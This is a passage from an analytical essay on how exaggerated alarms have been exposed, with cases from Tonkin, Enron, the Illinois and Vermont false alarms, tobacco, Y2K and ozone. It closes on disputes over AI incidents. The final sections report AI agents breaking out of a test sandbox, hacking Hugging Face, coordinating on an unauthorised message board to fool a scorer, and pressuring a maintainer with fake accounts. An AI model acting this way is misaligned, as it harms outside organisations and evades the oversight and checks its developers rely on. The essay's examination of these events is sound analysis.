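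Analysts at headquarters then suggested that other boats had attacked, so Hanyok checked whether any could have arrived in time. The shorter of the two possible routes was about 140 nautical miles, and the Maddox's first radar contact came two hours and 21 minutes after the supposed order. The boats would have had to average about 60 knots, which was faster than they could go. American operators had also heard North Vietnamese orders and position reports during the real attack on 2 August, but they heard none on the night of 4 August.

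The message about lost ships turned out to be two separate messages that headquarters had joined together. In the Philippine station's version of the first message, the sender had lost "two comrades", which fits the casualties of 2 August. The message was also sent too early to be a report on the battle. The sender filed it about an hour after the destroyers' first shots, while they were still firing, and it had to be written and encrypted by hand before that. Hanyok could not find the original Vietnamese text, which would have settled the wording.

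He judged the early misreadings to be errors, but concluded that the summaries issued from late on 4 August were "deliberately skewed". He found no memo ordering this and no sign that the White House had pressed for it. He thought the analysts believed the attack had happened and explained away evidence that did not fit. Johnson gained the authority, but the people who distorted the evidence apparently did so without his knowledge.

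In the NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), Louis Giles, the agency's policy director, disputed the charge of deliberate skewing. He accepted that there was no second attack, but pointed out that the agency had sent the individual reports to the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the military, and that Johnson knew of the doubt over "comrades" and "ships". Giles also described the chronology as an internal history for a few readers.

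Hanyok's *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006) presents a memo showing that the chronology began as a joint review for the heads of two intelligence agencies. It contains little about the wide circulation of the individual reports, which is the strongest part of Giles's case. Giles's claim that the agency had consistently called the intercepts inconclusive from 5 August is weaker, because the agency's 6 August summary claimed that they "demonstrate irrefutably" a planned attack.

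Hanyok's study appeared in early 2001, but in a classified journal. According to The New York Times' *Vietnam Study, Casting Doubts, Remains Secret*, agency historians began pushing for its release in 2002 and at first had their superiors' support. An unnamed intelligence official told the newspaper that this support faded in 2003 because senior people feared comparisons with the faulty intelligence on Iraq. In *Classified article in journal raises questions on Vietnam War* (Shrader, 2005), the agency's spokesman gave a more innocent reason for the delay, saying the agency wanted to release the original intercepts with the article to give readers more context. It eventually released them together, so both explanations may be true.

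The timing of the release suggests that publicity mattered more than either. Matthew Aid, an independent historian, had requested the study under the Freedom of Information Act in April 2004. When he learned that officials were trying to block it, he went to the *Times*, which ran its story on 31 October 2005. The National Security Archive's *Tonkin Gulf Intelligence "Skewed" According to Official History and Intercepts* (2005) recounts that the agency published the study about a month later, with more than 140 other documents.

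The public had reason to doubt the attack itself much earlier. The journalist I. F. Stone questioned it within weeks, and senators did so at hearings in 1968. The senators made little progress because the agency gave them only the reports in its own chronology and withheld the other nine-tenths. A second Senate committee got the same selection in 1975.

### Enron and the California blackouts

California opened its wholesale electricity market to competition in the late 1990s. Utilities had to buy most of their power at short-term prices, while regulators limited what utilities could charge households. In 2000 a drought cut hydroelectric supply in the West and wholesale prices soared. By January 2001 the state had rolling blackouts.

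Traders at Enron, an energy company based in Houston, found several ways to profit from the shortage:

- In "Death Star", Enron scheduled power to flow against the traffic on a crowded line. The state's grid operator paid for this because it should have relieved the congestion. Enron then scheduled the same power back to its starting point on lines outside the operator's control, so nothing moved and the line stayed crowded.
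- In "Get Shorty", it sold the operator reserve power that it did not have, expecting to buy back the commitment more cheaply before anyone needed the electricity.
- In "Ricochet", it sent Californian power out of the state, disguised where it came from and sold it back at a much higher price. One such trade with Oregon made more than $222,000 in three hours during the blackouts, according to the Associated Press' *How a Small Utility Exposed Enron Traders*.

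Enron also took real electricity off the market. On 16 January 2001 an Enron trader telephoned a power plant in Las Vegas and asked a worker to "come up with a reason to go down". The worker suggested maintenance that would look like a forced outage. Enron was recording the call, and NNBW's *New evidence* reported that the trader told the worker not to take notes because this was to be "a word-of-mouth kind of thing". The Los Angeles Times' *Tapes Reveal Enron's Power Plant Rigging* reported that the plant shut down for several hours the next day, when about half a million Californian homes and businesses lost power. The federal energy secretary had ordered suppliers to make power available.

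The plant produced only 52 megawatts. That could supply about 39,000 homes, based on the newspaper's figure elsewhere of 2.6 million homes for 3,500 megawatts, so this shutdown could not have caused the blackouts by itself. Investigators at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale electricity, took a similar view of the whole crisis. FERC's *Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (2003) found significant manipulation, but concluded that the manipulation would have failed without a real imbalance between supply and demand and a badly designed market. The traders knowingly made a real shortage worse, so the crisis was partly manufactured.

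The first hard evidence came from memos that Enron's own lawyers wrote in December 2000, with investigations looming, to explain the schemes. The memos stayed private until after Enron went bankrupt a year later and FERC opened an inquiry. According to an account on Electricity Forum, the company's new managers found them in spring 2002 and delivered them by hand to FERC, which put them on its website the same day, 6 May.

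Without those memos, the trading data might never have proved much. According to Modern Power Systems, the grid operator found many trades in its records that fitted the schemes, but could not tell for certain when, or even whether, traders had used them. A trade can look like the Death Star scheme and have an innocent purpose.

Energy traders record their calls as proof of spoken contracts, so there were also tapes of Enron's traders. The Justice Department had seized them but thought reviewing them would cost too much. FERC did not listen to them either, because the tapes were not its own. The Snohomish County Public Utility District, which supplies about 290,000 customers in Washington state, finally did. Enron was suing the district for $122 million after it cancelled an expensive contract. Over FERC's objections, the district obtained 2,800 hours of recordings, spent about $100,000 on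 them and hired a dozen temporary workers, who transcribed a little over a third. The transcripts became public in 2004 and showed traders joking about the money they were stealing from "Grandma Millie" in California.

The tapes leave little doubt that the traders wanted money. Feinstein, then a senator, read out a transcript in which one trader boasts of exporting about 400 megawatts from California during a declared power emergency. S. David Freeman, a California energy official, recalled Enron's chairman, Kenneth Lay, telling him that he had "smart guys out there who can always figure out how to make money", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Paper Trail Points to Roots of Energy Crisis*.

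Enron had nothing to gain from emergency powers and much to lose. Its traders joked that President George W. Bush was too close to Lay to cap prices, and Feinstein accused the company of using its influence to delay caps. The new authority that came out of the crisis went to federal regulators. FERC limited prices across the West in June 2001. At the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources hearing *Energy Market Manipulation* (2002), FERC's chairman, Pat Wood, said he was setting up a market-oversight office of perhaps 80 to 100 people. Enron had lobbied hard in the 1990s, but for deregulation, which would loosen control over electricity. A company can therefore manufacture a crisis without seeking power over a technology, and the officials who gain power from the crisis may have had no part in causing it.

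### What made some exposures quick

The times below run from the claim, or from the start of the conduct, to the first substantial public exposure.

| Case | Time to exposure | Route | Record that made it possible | Was the authority withdrawn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown's campaign against alternating current, 1888 | 15 months | Stolen letters in a newspaper | Private correspondence | He never got his voltage limit; New York kept its generators |
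| Military case for seizing the telephones, 1918 | None; the older motive was already public | Burleson's own reports | Post Office reports from 1913 on | Yes, in 1919, after anger over rates |
| Radio disorder, 1926 | 64 years to the main accusation, still unproven | Academic article | Court rulings and memoirs | No, Congress made it permanent |
| AT&T's ban on outside equipment, 1948 | 20 years | Courts and regulators | Case records and the devices themselves | Yes, in 1968 |
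| Tonkin intelligence, 1964 | 41 years | Agency historian, then a records request and the press | Archived intercepts | Yes, but in 1971, long before the study |
| Rimm's pornography figures, 1995 | 2 weeks | Expert criticism | The published study | Grassley's bill never passed |
| Enron's trading, 2000 | About 2 years (memos), 4 years (tapes) | Company disclosure, then a lawsuit | Legal memos and recorded calls | Enron sought none |
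| Film industry's piracy figure, 2005 | Over 2 years | The association's own correction | Its survey data | No, the campus rule passed afterwards |
| Federal counterfeiting estimates | Several years | Government auditors | None; the auditors found no underlying studies | The figures supported no single power |
| The 54 "plots", 2013 | 4 months | Senate questioning, then an oversight board | Classified case files | Partly, in 2015 |
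| The FBI's 7,775 locked phones, 2017 | About 6 months | Internal check, then a newspaper | Three FBI databases | Congress never granted it |
| Gatwick drone, 2018 | Unresolved | Police inquiry | No authenticated image | No |
| New Jersey drones, 2024 | About a month | Joint statement by federal agencies | Tips the FBI had checked | No, Congress widened the powers in 2025 |

Public data does not explain why some cases ended faster than others. Rimm's case had open evidence and ended quickly. But anyone could have tried a Hush-A-Phone in 1948, and AT&T's ban still lasted 20 years because only regulators and courts could remove it. Burleson had been publishing his real reasons for wanting control of the telephones since 1913, and he got it anyway. Secret evidence does not always mean a long wait either, since the claim about 54 plots was discredited in four months.

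Preserved records determine whether an accusation can ever be settled. Investigators had no image from Gatwick and no working papers behind the FBI's counterfeiting estimate, so they could say only that the claims were unproven. But good records can also sit unread, as Enron's tapes did for a few years and the Tonkin intercepts did for decades.

The two NSA cases are the most informative to compare, because the evidence in both was in classified files at the same agency. In 1968 the senators depended on what the agency chose to send them, whereas in 2013 and 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board could read the files itself. Independent access probably explains much of why exposure took 41 years in the first case and a few months in the second. It can't explain the whole difference, because Edward Snowden's leak had already made the telephone programme front-page news.

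Exposure also requires someone with a reason to investigate. Snohomish stood to lose $122 million, so it was worth spending $100,000 to transcribe the tapes. The agencies that turned down the tapes didn't have that much at stake. The *Sun* had a scandal to print, and Rimm's critics were trying to stop a law.

The exposures also differ in how much they proved. The quick ones showed that a number was wrong, but not whether anyone had meant to mislead. Evidence of what people knew took longer to emerge and came from private letters, internal memos, recorded calls and a historian's reconstruction. Directly comparing the exposure that took two weeks with the one that took 41 years would therefore be misleading.

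Exposing an exaggeration seldom ended the powers gained from it. The main exceptions are AT&T's ban and the NSA's bulk collection. The other powers that ended did so for different reasons.

### The cases nobody caught

Thirteen cases are too few to support a statistical rule, and they are not a random sample. Nearly all are included because somebody exposed or at least seriously challenged the claim. A deception that worked perfectly would look like an ordinary emergency and be missing from the table. The typical delay is therefore longer than these figures suggest, but nobody can say by how much because undetected cases can't be counted.

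The table may also make recent exposures look faster than they are. Any exaggeration from 2013 that has been exposed so far came out within 13 years. If officials misused intelligence that year as thoroughly as they did in the Tonkin affair, and exposure takes as long, the public will learn of it in 2054. So the run of short delays since 1995 is weak evidence that detection has improved.

Famous cases are more likely to leave records that historians can study. Gordon Blake, who directed the NSA in 1964, later recalled that the agency destroyed roughly 700 tons of paper a year. Hanyok argued that much of the Tonkin material escaped because the event was so important. Records of a smaller false alarm from the same summer would probably have been destroyed.

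## How can exaggeration be told from honest error and from real danger?

Small false alarms are sometimes well documented. Reporters and investigators reconstructed two almost step by step, the supposed hacks of an Illinois water pump in 2011 and the Vermont power grid in 2016. Politicians repeated both claims, which were badly wrong, but nobody has shown that anyone lied. An honest error can look very much like an exaggeration from the outside.

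### The water pump in Illinois

In June 2011, Jim Mimlitz was on holiday in Russia with his family when someone from the Curran-Gardner water district, near Springfield, Illinois, phoned him and asked him to look at some charts on the district's control computer. His small company had helped set up the control system. He logged in under his own username, read the charts, and did not mention that he was in Russia.

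Five months later a pump failed. According to *Comedy of Errors Led to False ‘Water-Pump Hack’ Report* (Zetter, 2011), a repairman looked through the system's logs on 8 November and noticed the Russian internet address beside Mimlitz's username. The district told the Environmental Protection Agency as a precaution, and the news reached the Illinois Statewide Terrorism and Intelligence Center, a fusion centre where state police and federal agencies pool intelligence.

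On 10 November the centre issued a report, "Public Water District Cyber Intrusion". The centre assumed that a hacker had stolen Mimlitz's password, and reported that the intruder had switched the control system on and off until the pump burned out. Nobody had called Mimlitz to ask whether he had been in Russia.

The report went out on a restricted mailing list and reached Joe Weiss, a security consultant who had been predicting such an attack for years. He blogged about the report and gave details to reporters. The Department of Homeland Security warned at the outset that the report contained no "credible corroborated data", but the warning had little effect, as Time's *Hackers Blow Up Illinois Water Utility…or Not* shows. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, wrote that the debate over whether such attacks were possible was over because "we have an existence proof".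 Representative Jim Langevin called the "potential attack" a wake-up call. He had a bill before Congress that would have let Homeland Security regulate the security of private utilities' networks.

Homeland Security's emergency team for industrial control systems, ICS-CERT, learned of the report only on 16 November. Its staff went to the plant, interviewed people, inspected the equipment and collected the logs. A week later, the team announced in its *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011) that it and the FBI had found no evidence of an intrusion, a stolen password or malicious traffic from Russia. Mimlitz said the logs showed an electrical or mechanical fault. Time reported the correction inaccurately, telling its readers that the contractor in Russia had caused the malfunction, when he had only read some charts five months earlier.

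Careless assumptions could easily explain most of this, but not the claim that the intruder switched the system on and off, because Mimlitz found nothing like that in the logs. Nobody has explained where that claim came from. The state police said that Homeland Security and other agencies had compiled the report. A Homeland Security official replied that if the report had been the department's own, six of its offices would have had to approve it, and that no such review had taken place. The state police were mainly investigating how Weiss had got a copy.

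Honest error is still the best explanation. Someone inventing an attack would be foolish to pick one that the plant's own logs could disprove within days. Homeland Security stood to gain power from Langevin's bill, which did not pass, yet its own investigators disproved the story. A case against the report's writers would have to show what they knew and that they wanted some authority for themselves, and this one shows neither.

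### The laptop in Vermont

On 29 December 2016 the FBI and Homeland Security published technical details of "Grizzly Steppe", their name for the Russian operation that had broken into the Democratic Party's servers. They listed internet addresses connected with it and asked companies to search for them. The next morning, while the Burlington Electric Department, a city-owned utility, was searching, an employee opened his Yahoo email and his laptop connected to an address on the list. The utility took the laptop off its network and told the federal authorities.

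The match was very weak evidence of Russian hacking. At least 30 percent of the listed addresses belonged to widely used servers, including some run by Yahoo and Amazon, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Vermont utility apparently not a target of Russian hacking*, a reprint of the *Washington Post*'s own follow-up. Millions of people visit Yahoo's mail servers every day. The agencies had cautioned in their document that some traffic from these addresses might be legitimate.

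Officials told the *Post* about the alert before anyone had investigated it. At about eight that evening the newspaper reported that Russian hackers had penetrated the American electricity grid through a utility in Vermont. The laptop had no connection to the grid's controls. In *What the Washington Post's Hacked Electrical Grid Report Got Wrong*, Hackett (2017) could not tell whether the officials had passed on bad information, the reporters had made false assumptions, or both.

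Late on Friday, the utility announced that the problem was confined to one laptop. Snopes found that the *Post* then took almost an hour to change its headline, although the newspaper later described its correction as immediate. In the new headline, the *Post* still reported that a Russian operation had hacked a Vermont utility.

The utility had added to the confusion. Burlington Electric Department (2016) said on Friday that it had "detected the malware", but in a later statement that weekend it mentioned only "suspicious Internet traffic". In an editor's note, reproduced in iMediaEthics' *U.S. Electric Grid not penetrated by Russian hackers, WashPost posts Editor's note*, the *Post* withdrew the claim about the grid but still called the computer "hacked". It did not report until Monday that investigators were finding no link to a Russian attack on the utility. They did find malicious software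 on the laptop, a common criminal toolkit that was probably unrelated.

Senator Patrick Leahy condemned the Russians on Saturday for trying to get into utilities so they could perhaps shut down the grid "in the middle of winter", according to VTDigger. The *Post* had changed its headline by then. Leahy backed down on Wednesday in a statement that did not mention Russia.

The *Post*'s defence of its reporting was less excusable than the original mistake. A spokeswoman said that reporters had contacted both of Vermont's main utilities before publishing, and quoted a sentence saying so that she attributed to the first version of the story. Connecticut Public's *Botched Washington Post Report Launches Burlington Electric Into National Spotlight* (2017) found no such sentence in an archived copy of that version. Burlington Electric's manager said the newspaper first tried to reach him ten minutes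 after it published. The spokeswoman may have been looking at a later version, but people who make an error in good faith can be more at fault if they then defend it without checking.

Some officials also worried that the leak would make other utilities stop reporting suspicious traffic for fear of ending up in the news, though Burlington's manager said his utility would keep cooperating.

Neither episode shows that fears of such attacks were silly. In December 2015, a year before the Vermont story, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. Bellovin was right that attacks on utilities were possible, but the Illinois pump was not evidence of that.

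### True alarms that looked invented

People who have learned to spot false alarms can also dismiss real dangers, and some companies have encouraged them to. In December 1953 the heads of nearly all the major American cigarette makers met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the growing evidence that smoking caused disease. *Conspiring to Fight Science* says they turned to public relations. Their adviser, John W. Hill, persuaded them to pay for science instead of shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. In 1954 they set up a research committee, whose work helped keep the controversy over smoking going.

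The tobacco company Brown & Williamson planned to accuse its critics of amplifying a crisis for their own ends. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* quotes an unusually frank line from a proposal written at the company in 1969, "Doubt is our product". One objective in an accompanying document was to free the public of the "false conviction" that cigarettes cause lung cancer, which the company blamed partly on "publicity-seeking opportunists". Another was to expose a developing pattern of attack on American free enterprise.

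Cigarettes do cause lung cancer, but the accusation was superficially plausible because health officials gained authority from the alarm about smoking, including the power to put warnings on cigarette packets. *The science of spin* uses the term "manufactured doubt" for deliberate misrepresentations of knowable facts, such as this accusation. Its other examples include asbestos companies and the National Football League's treatment of brain injuries.

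Proof of the tobacco industry's bad faith came late, after about as long a wait as for the Tonkin intercepts. *The Policy Dystopia Model* (Smith and McDaniel, 2016) dates it to 1994, when someone leaked a few thousand of the industry's documents, and to 1998, when a legal settlement with 46 states released millions more. The documents showed that the industry had known its products were carcinogenic and addictive (*Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*). In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler found "overwhelming evidence" that the companies had violated racketeering law (California Healthline, *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*). An appeals court upheld most of her decision three years later (Tobacco Control Laws, *United States, et al. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al*).

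Those documents showed what the companies knew, but medical studies had already established that smoking was dangerous. Doctors had published strong evidence by 1950, and the US surgeon general summarized it in a widely reported review in 1964. A reader could have judged the studies without an opinion on anybody's motives.

The year 2000 computer problem is harder to judge because people acted on the warning. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year. In 1999, a program calculating the age of someone born in 1970 would subtract 70 from 99 and get 29, but in 2000 it would subtract 70 from 00 and get minus 70. Governments and companies around the world spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and repairing such faults. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people decided that the consultants paid for the repairs had invented the danger.

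But we would expect a quiet New Year whether the danger was invented or the repairs worked. We can separate the two by looking at computers that nobody had repaired properly. In February 1999, a technician running a test at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally moved the date forward on a system that had not yet been upgraded. The plant's monitoring computers crashed, and staff took about seven hours to restore them. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women for several months in 2000 and gave more than 150 of them the wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

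So the year 2000 problem was real, but it is less clear that it justified all the spending. Countries such as Italy and Russia did much less about it and also had few serious failures. They may have depended less on computers, or benefited from repairs that foreign software companies had already paid for, but richer countries may still have overspent. Some publicists could have exaggerated a real danger.

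The ozone layer is the clearest case of a company profiting from a true alarm. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine that destroys the ozone shielding people from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, spent the next decade arguing that the evidence did not justify strict limits. In 1986 it supported an international limit. Early in March 1988 its chairman still told senators that the science did not call for dramatic cuts. Within weeks, after a scientific panel reported that ozone was thinning over the northern hemisphere too, the company promised to stop making CFCs.

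DuPont had commercial reasons to change sides, which made it a bootlegger in Yandle's terms. CFCs were cheap, and many competitors made them. The substitutes cost several times as much, so hardly anyone would buy them while CFCs remained legal. DuPont had been working on substitutes since the 1970s, so restrictions would create a market in which it had a head start.

The ozone hole was real, though a sceptic in 1988 could have cited all this to call the scare a marketing campaign. British scientists with nothing to sell had found the hole over Antarctica, and research aircraft had flown into it in 1987 and measured ozone falling where reactive chlorine rose. DuPont also had a financial motive when it was resisting limits, so its interests help to explain when it changed its position, but nobody could have used them to judge which position was right.

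### How much a motive proves

An invented example shows why. Suppose that 20 percent of all alarms are exaggerated. The speaker stands to gain in 90 percent of the exaggerated alarms, but also in 70 percent of the sound ones, since the people who know most about a danger often work for a company or agency that the response would benefit. Suppose also that speakers withhold evidence that others could check in 60 percent of exaggerated alarms and 20 percent of sound ones. Out of 1,000 alarms:

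| What the listener knows | Exaggerated alarms | Sound alarms | Chance of exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the speaker | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| The speaker stands to gain | 180 | 560 | 24% |
| The speaker stands to gain and withholds evidence | 108 | 112 | 49% |
| The speaker stands to gain but releases the evidence | 72 | 448 | 14% |
| The speaker has nothing to gain | 20 | 240 | 8% |

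In this example, learning that the speaker stands to gain raises the chance of exaggeration only from 20 to 24 percent, because most speakers with sound alarms stand to gain too. Withholding evidence is a much stronger sign of exaggeration, because it is three times as common among exaggerated alarms as among sound ones. A speaker who stands to gain but releases the evidence deserves more trust than one the listener knows nothing about. This matters in the 2026 dispute over AI incidents, where nearly everyone with inside knowledge has something to gain or lose.

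Finding that a speaker has *nothing* to gain is more informative, since it cuts the chance to 8 percent. Speakers who do have something to gain therefore have a reason to fake independence. Harold Brown, for example, tried hard to appear independent of Edison.

The 49 percent figure assumes that speakers who stand to gain withhold evidence no more often than other speakers, both among exaggerated alarms and among sound ones. This could easily be false, because a company with profits at stake also has trade secrets and may withhold evidence even when its warning is accurate. If speakers who stand to gain withhold evidence in 40 percent of sound alarms instead of 20 percent, the number of sound alarms in that row doubles to 224 and the chance of exaggeration falls to about 33 percent.

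Even with a 49 percent chance of being exaggerated, the alarm is slightly more likely to be sound. That chance justifies demanding the evidence but not ignoring the warning. An exaggerated alarm can still concern a real danger, as the one about New York's overhead wires did.

### Signs an outsider can check

Public data can still mislead, so the table's yes-or-no treatment of withheld evidence is too simple. The agencies behind the Grizzly Steppe list released a great deal of data, and the Vermont alarm started because a utility used it as instructed. The NSA gave senators a selection of genuine Tonkin reports that left out nearly all the evidence that the attack hadn't happened. A better test is whether an outsider could use the released material to discover that a claim is false, which usually requires the complete records and an explanation of how they were collected. Secrecy can also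 be justified. A company that publishes full details of an unrepaired software flaw helps the people who would exploit it.

Honest speakers usually say how sure they are and what would change their minds. These qualifications tend to get lost when other people repeat the claim, as happened to the caution about legitimate traffic. A listener should therefore look for them in the original document before blaming its writers. A speaker can also mention a doubt and then argue as if it didn't exist. Langevin spoke of a "potential attack" but treated it as a reason for utilities to wake up. A speaker who sounds careful may also be trying to delay action on an established danger, as the tobacco companies did by systematically stressing uncertainty.

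Prompt correction is good evidence of honesty when the person who made the claim finds the error and loses something by admitting it. Homeland Security had little to lose in Illinois because it could blame the fusion centre. The *Post* changed its headline the same night, but only after the utility had contradicted it, and the new version was wrong too. A correction can also come too late to matter, as when Congress kept the campus file-sharing rule after the film studios had withdrawn their figure. The lack of a prompt correction is weaker evidence of dishonesty, because a true warning needs no correction and a careful investigation of a doubtful one can take months.

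The proposed remedy is often the easiest part of a claim to check, because the speaker has to describe it in public. Brown's 300-volt limit would have crippled Edison's competitors without dealing with the worn insulation that was killing people. A mismatch like this suggests that the speaker wants something besides safety. It doesn't suggest that the danger is false, since opportunists often attach unrelated demands to real emergencies. A modest proposal doesn't guarantee honesty either, because a clever exaggerator will ask for something that sounds reasonable. And a drastic remedy is sometimes right. In 1987 governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs, and by 1990 they had concluded that this was not enough and agreed to phase them out completely.

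## Are AI companies and officials exaggerating AI incidents to shape regulation?

On 13 November 2025 the AI company Anthropic announced that it had disrupted an espionage campaign in which its model, Claude, did most of the hacking. Chris Murphy, a US senator, responded on social media that AI regulation had to become a national priority at once. Yann LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which released open models that anyone could download and run. He told Murphy, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture," and said these people were scaring everyone with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open models out of existence.

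### Two disputes in November 2025

Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group for the campaign. Qasim (2025) reported in *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* that the targets included government agencies, big technology firms, banks and chemical manufacturers, and that the attackers got into a small number of them. Anthropic put Claude's share of the work at 80 to 90 percent, but that figure depends on how one counts the work. If Claude sends 900 routine requests while a person picks the target and decides what to steal, counting requests would attribute nearly all of the work to Claude even though it made few of the decisions.

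Security researchers wanted evidence they could check. A company that reports an intrusion usually publishes technical traces, such as internet addresses, so that others can search their own systems for them. Anthropic published none and named no victims, and the researcher Kevin Beaumont was among those who complained. Anthropic also first said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then quickly corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. The error had made the attack sound hundreds of times faster than it was.

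Other details do not fit LeCun's charge well. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had often overstated its findings to the attackers and sometimes invented them, which made the campaign less frightening. Anthropic also did not ask for a law in the report. It recommended that security teams use AI for defence, so a sales motive is easier to see than a regulatory one.

The other dispute was over a 2025 working paper that a research group at MIT's business school wrote with employees of a company that sells AI-based security software. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* attributed to AI about 80 percent of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. The researchers had counted attacks by gangs they classed as AI users, so a gang that once used a chatbot to edit a ransom note would have all of its attacks counted.

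Beaumont, who tracks these gangs, said the paper offered no evidence for classing nearly all the major ones this way. It even listed Emotet as AI-driven, though police had broken up that malware's network in early 2021. MIT took the paper down within days of the criticism, and one of the researchers said an updated version was coming. Like Marty Rimm's 83.5 percent, the number was easy to discredit because the paper was public.

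### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI meant to keep the models isolated, but while looking for ways to cheat on the test, they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before anyone had traced it to OpenAI. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert three days later. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and admitted its part the next day.

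Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices at the company's invitation. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), estimates that about 1,200 AI agents, each a separate run of a model, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had never authorised. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

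Many of these agents had tasks that could not be solved honestly. They had found ways to get the right answers by cheating, but expected the automatic scorer to check their methods, so they looked for ways to fool it. They attacked another company to do this, but OpenAI's scorer did not check how agents got their answers.

The investigation had serious limits. OpenAI set the investigation's dates and questions, and could remove non-public information from the published version. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, lists what they could not examine, including how well the safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended and whether OpenAI's response was adequate. They took no payment, but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. They also acknowledged that, while editing, they had considered that their report might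 discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, though they stood by their findings. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, adds that OpenAI gave them no access to the internal model mainly responsible and had failed to preserve about 10 percent of the agents' logs.

Breached.Company (2026), a site that covers security breaches, counts four independent accounts, from OpenAI, Hugging Face, the outside investigators and a software supplier, and finds that they agree on the forensics. The investigators' account is not fully independent, since they worked from OpenAI's data and did not check OpenAI's own report. Hugging Face's account matters most because the company had its own records and its business depends on the open models that LeCun thought the alarmists wanted to ban. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded from the incident that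 every defender should have broad access to AI. If OpenAI had invented or inflated the intrusion to get open models restricted, Delangue would have had the evidence and the motive to object.

OpenAI's first account understated the incident in some ways. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the incident "unprecedented" and encouraged security teams to apply for access to its models. But the headline was about partnering with Hugging Face, and the announcement didn't mention the message board. It said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally, but not that the discovery had taken about a week.

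The worst details came out in August, when OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) disclosed that one of the company's teams had noticed in late May that agents were using a message board, and that the people who handled a related security problem in early July had not understood its significance. A company trying to exaggerate the incident would have been unlikely to leave the message board out of its first announcement, though OpenAI may not yet have known how large a part the board had played.

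People still disagree about what the incident means. OpenAI now calls it a "warning shot", and one of the investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls it a major warning shot that might be the last. Newport accepts in *Has AI Gone Rogue?* that the events happened but disputes that they show AI systems developing a mind of their own. Ahmed (2026) thinks "going rogue" is a misleading metaphor for models whose makers should have set safe limits on them.

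The evidence supports part of each view. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but attacked it anyway, so poor security is not the whole explanation. But Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They mostly tried to trick the scorer, which is narrower than the "elaborate cover up" Kahn describes. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel went further than Kahn and presented the agents' message-board activity as several AI "civilizations". Outsiders would need much deeper access to determine why the models behaved this way. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks they would have to run the models themselves and search the training data.

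### Claude in other people's systems

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. After reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic reported on 30 July that Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a contractor had left the connection open. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them. Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reports that Anthropic found a fourth case in September.

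In a July test at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* notes that the institute had given the model internet access on purpose. An accidentally open connection therefore cannot explain the incident. The institute itself disclosed the incident on 4 August and says that no harm resulted.

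No fully independent party has investigated this case. The institute examined its own test, and Anthropic examined its own model. Both had reasons to play the incident down, yet Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls Claude's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the institute replayed the scenario to test whether the model had attacked only because it thought it was in an exercise. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. When the researchers asked it separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much their behaviour has improved.

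The third disclosure, on 9 October, was about government websites. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, quote a White House statement that accused Anthropic of "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". A State Department official gave them a less alarming account, in which an Anthropic model had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public web form, 19 of them in August. The official said that the department had processed none of the applications and that nobody had hacked its systems. Philadelphia's police said they had received a false tip about a murder from another Anthropic model.

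Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact", according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). That is also hard to check. Besides submitting forms, the models had exploited basic software flaws and got around restrictions on public data. Anthropic did not name the organisations, because some had asked it not to, so outsiders cannot tell whether the more serious actions involved a government site. The public accounts come from Anthropic and the officials it notified.

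### The accusation of September 2026

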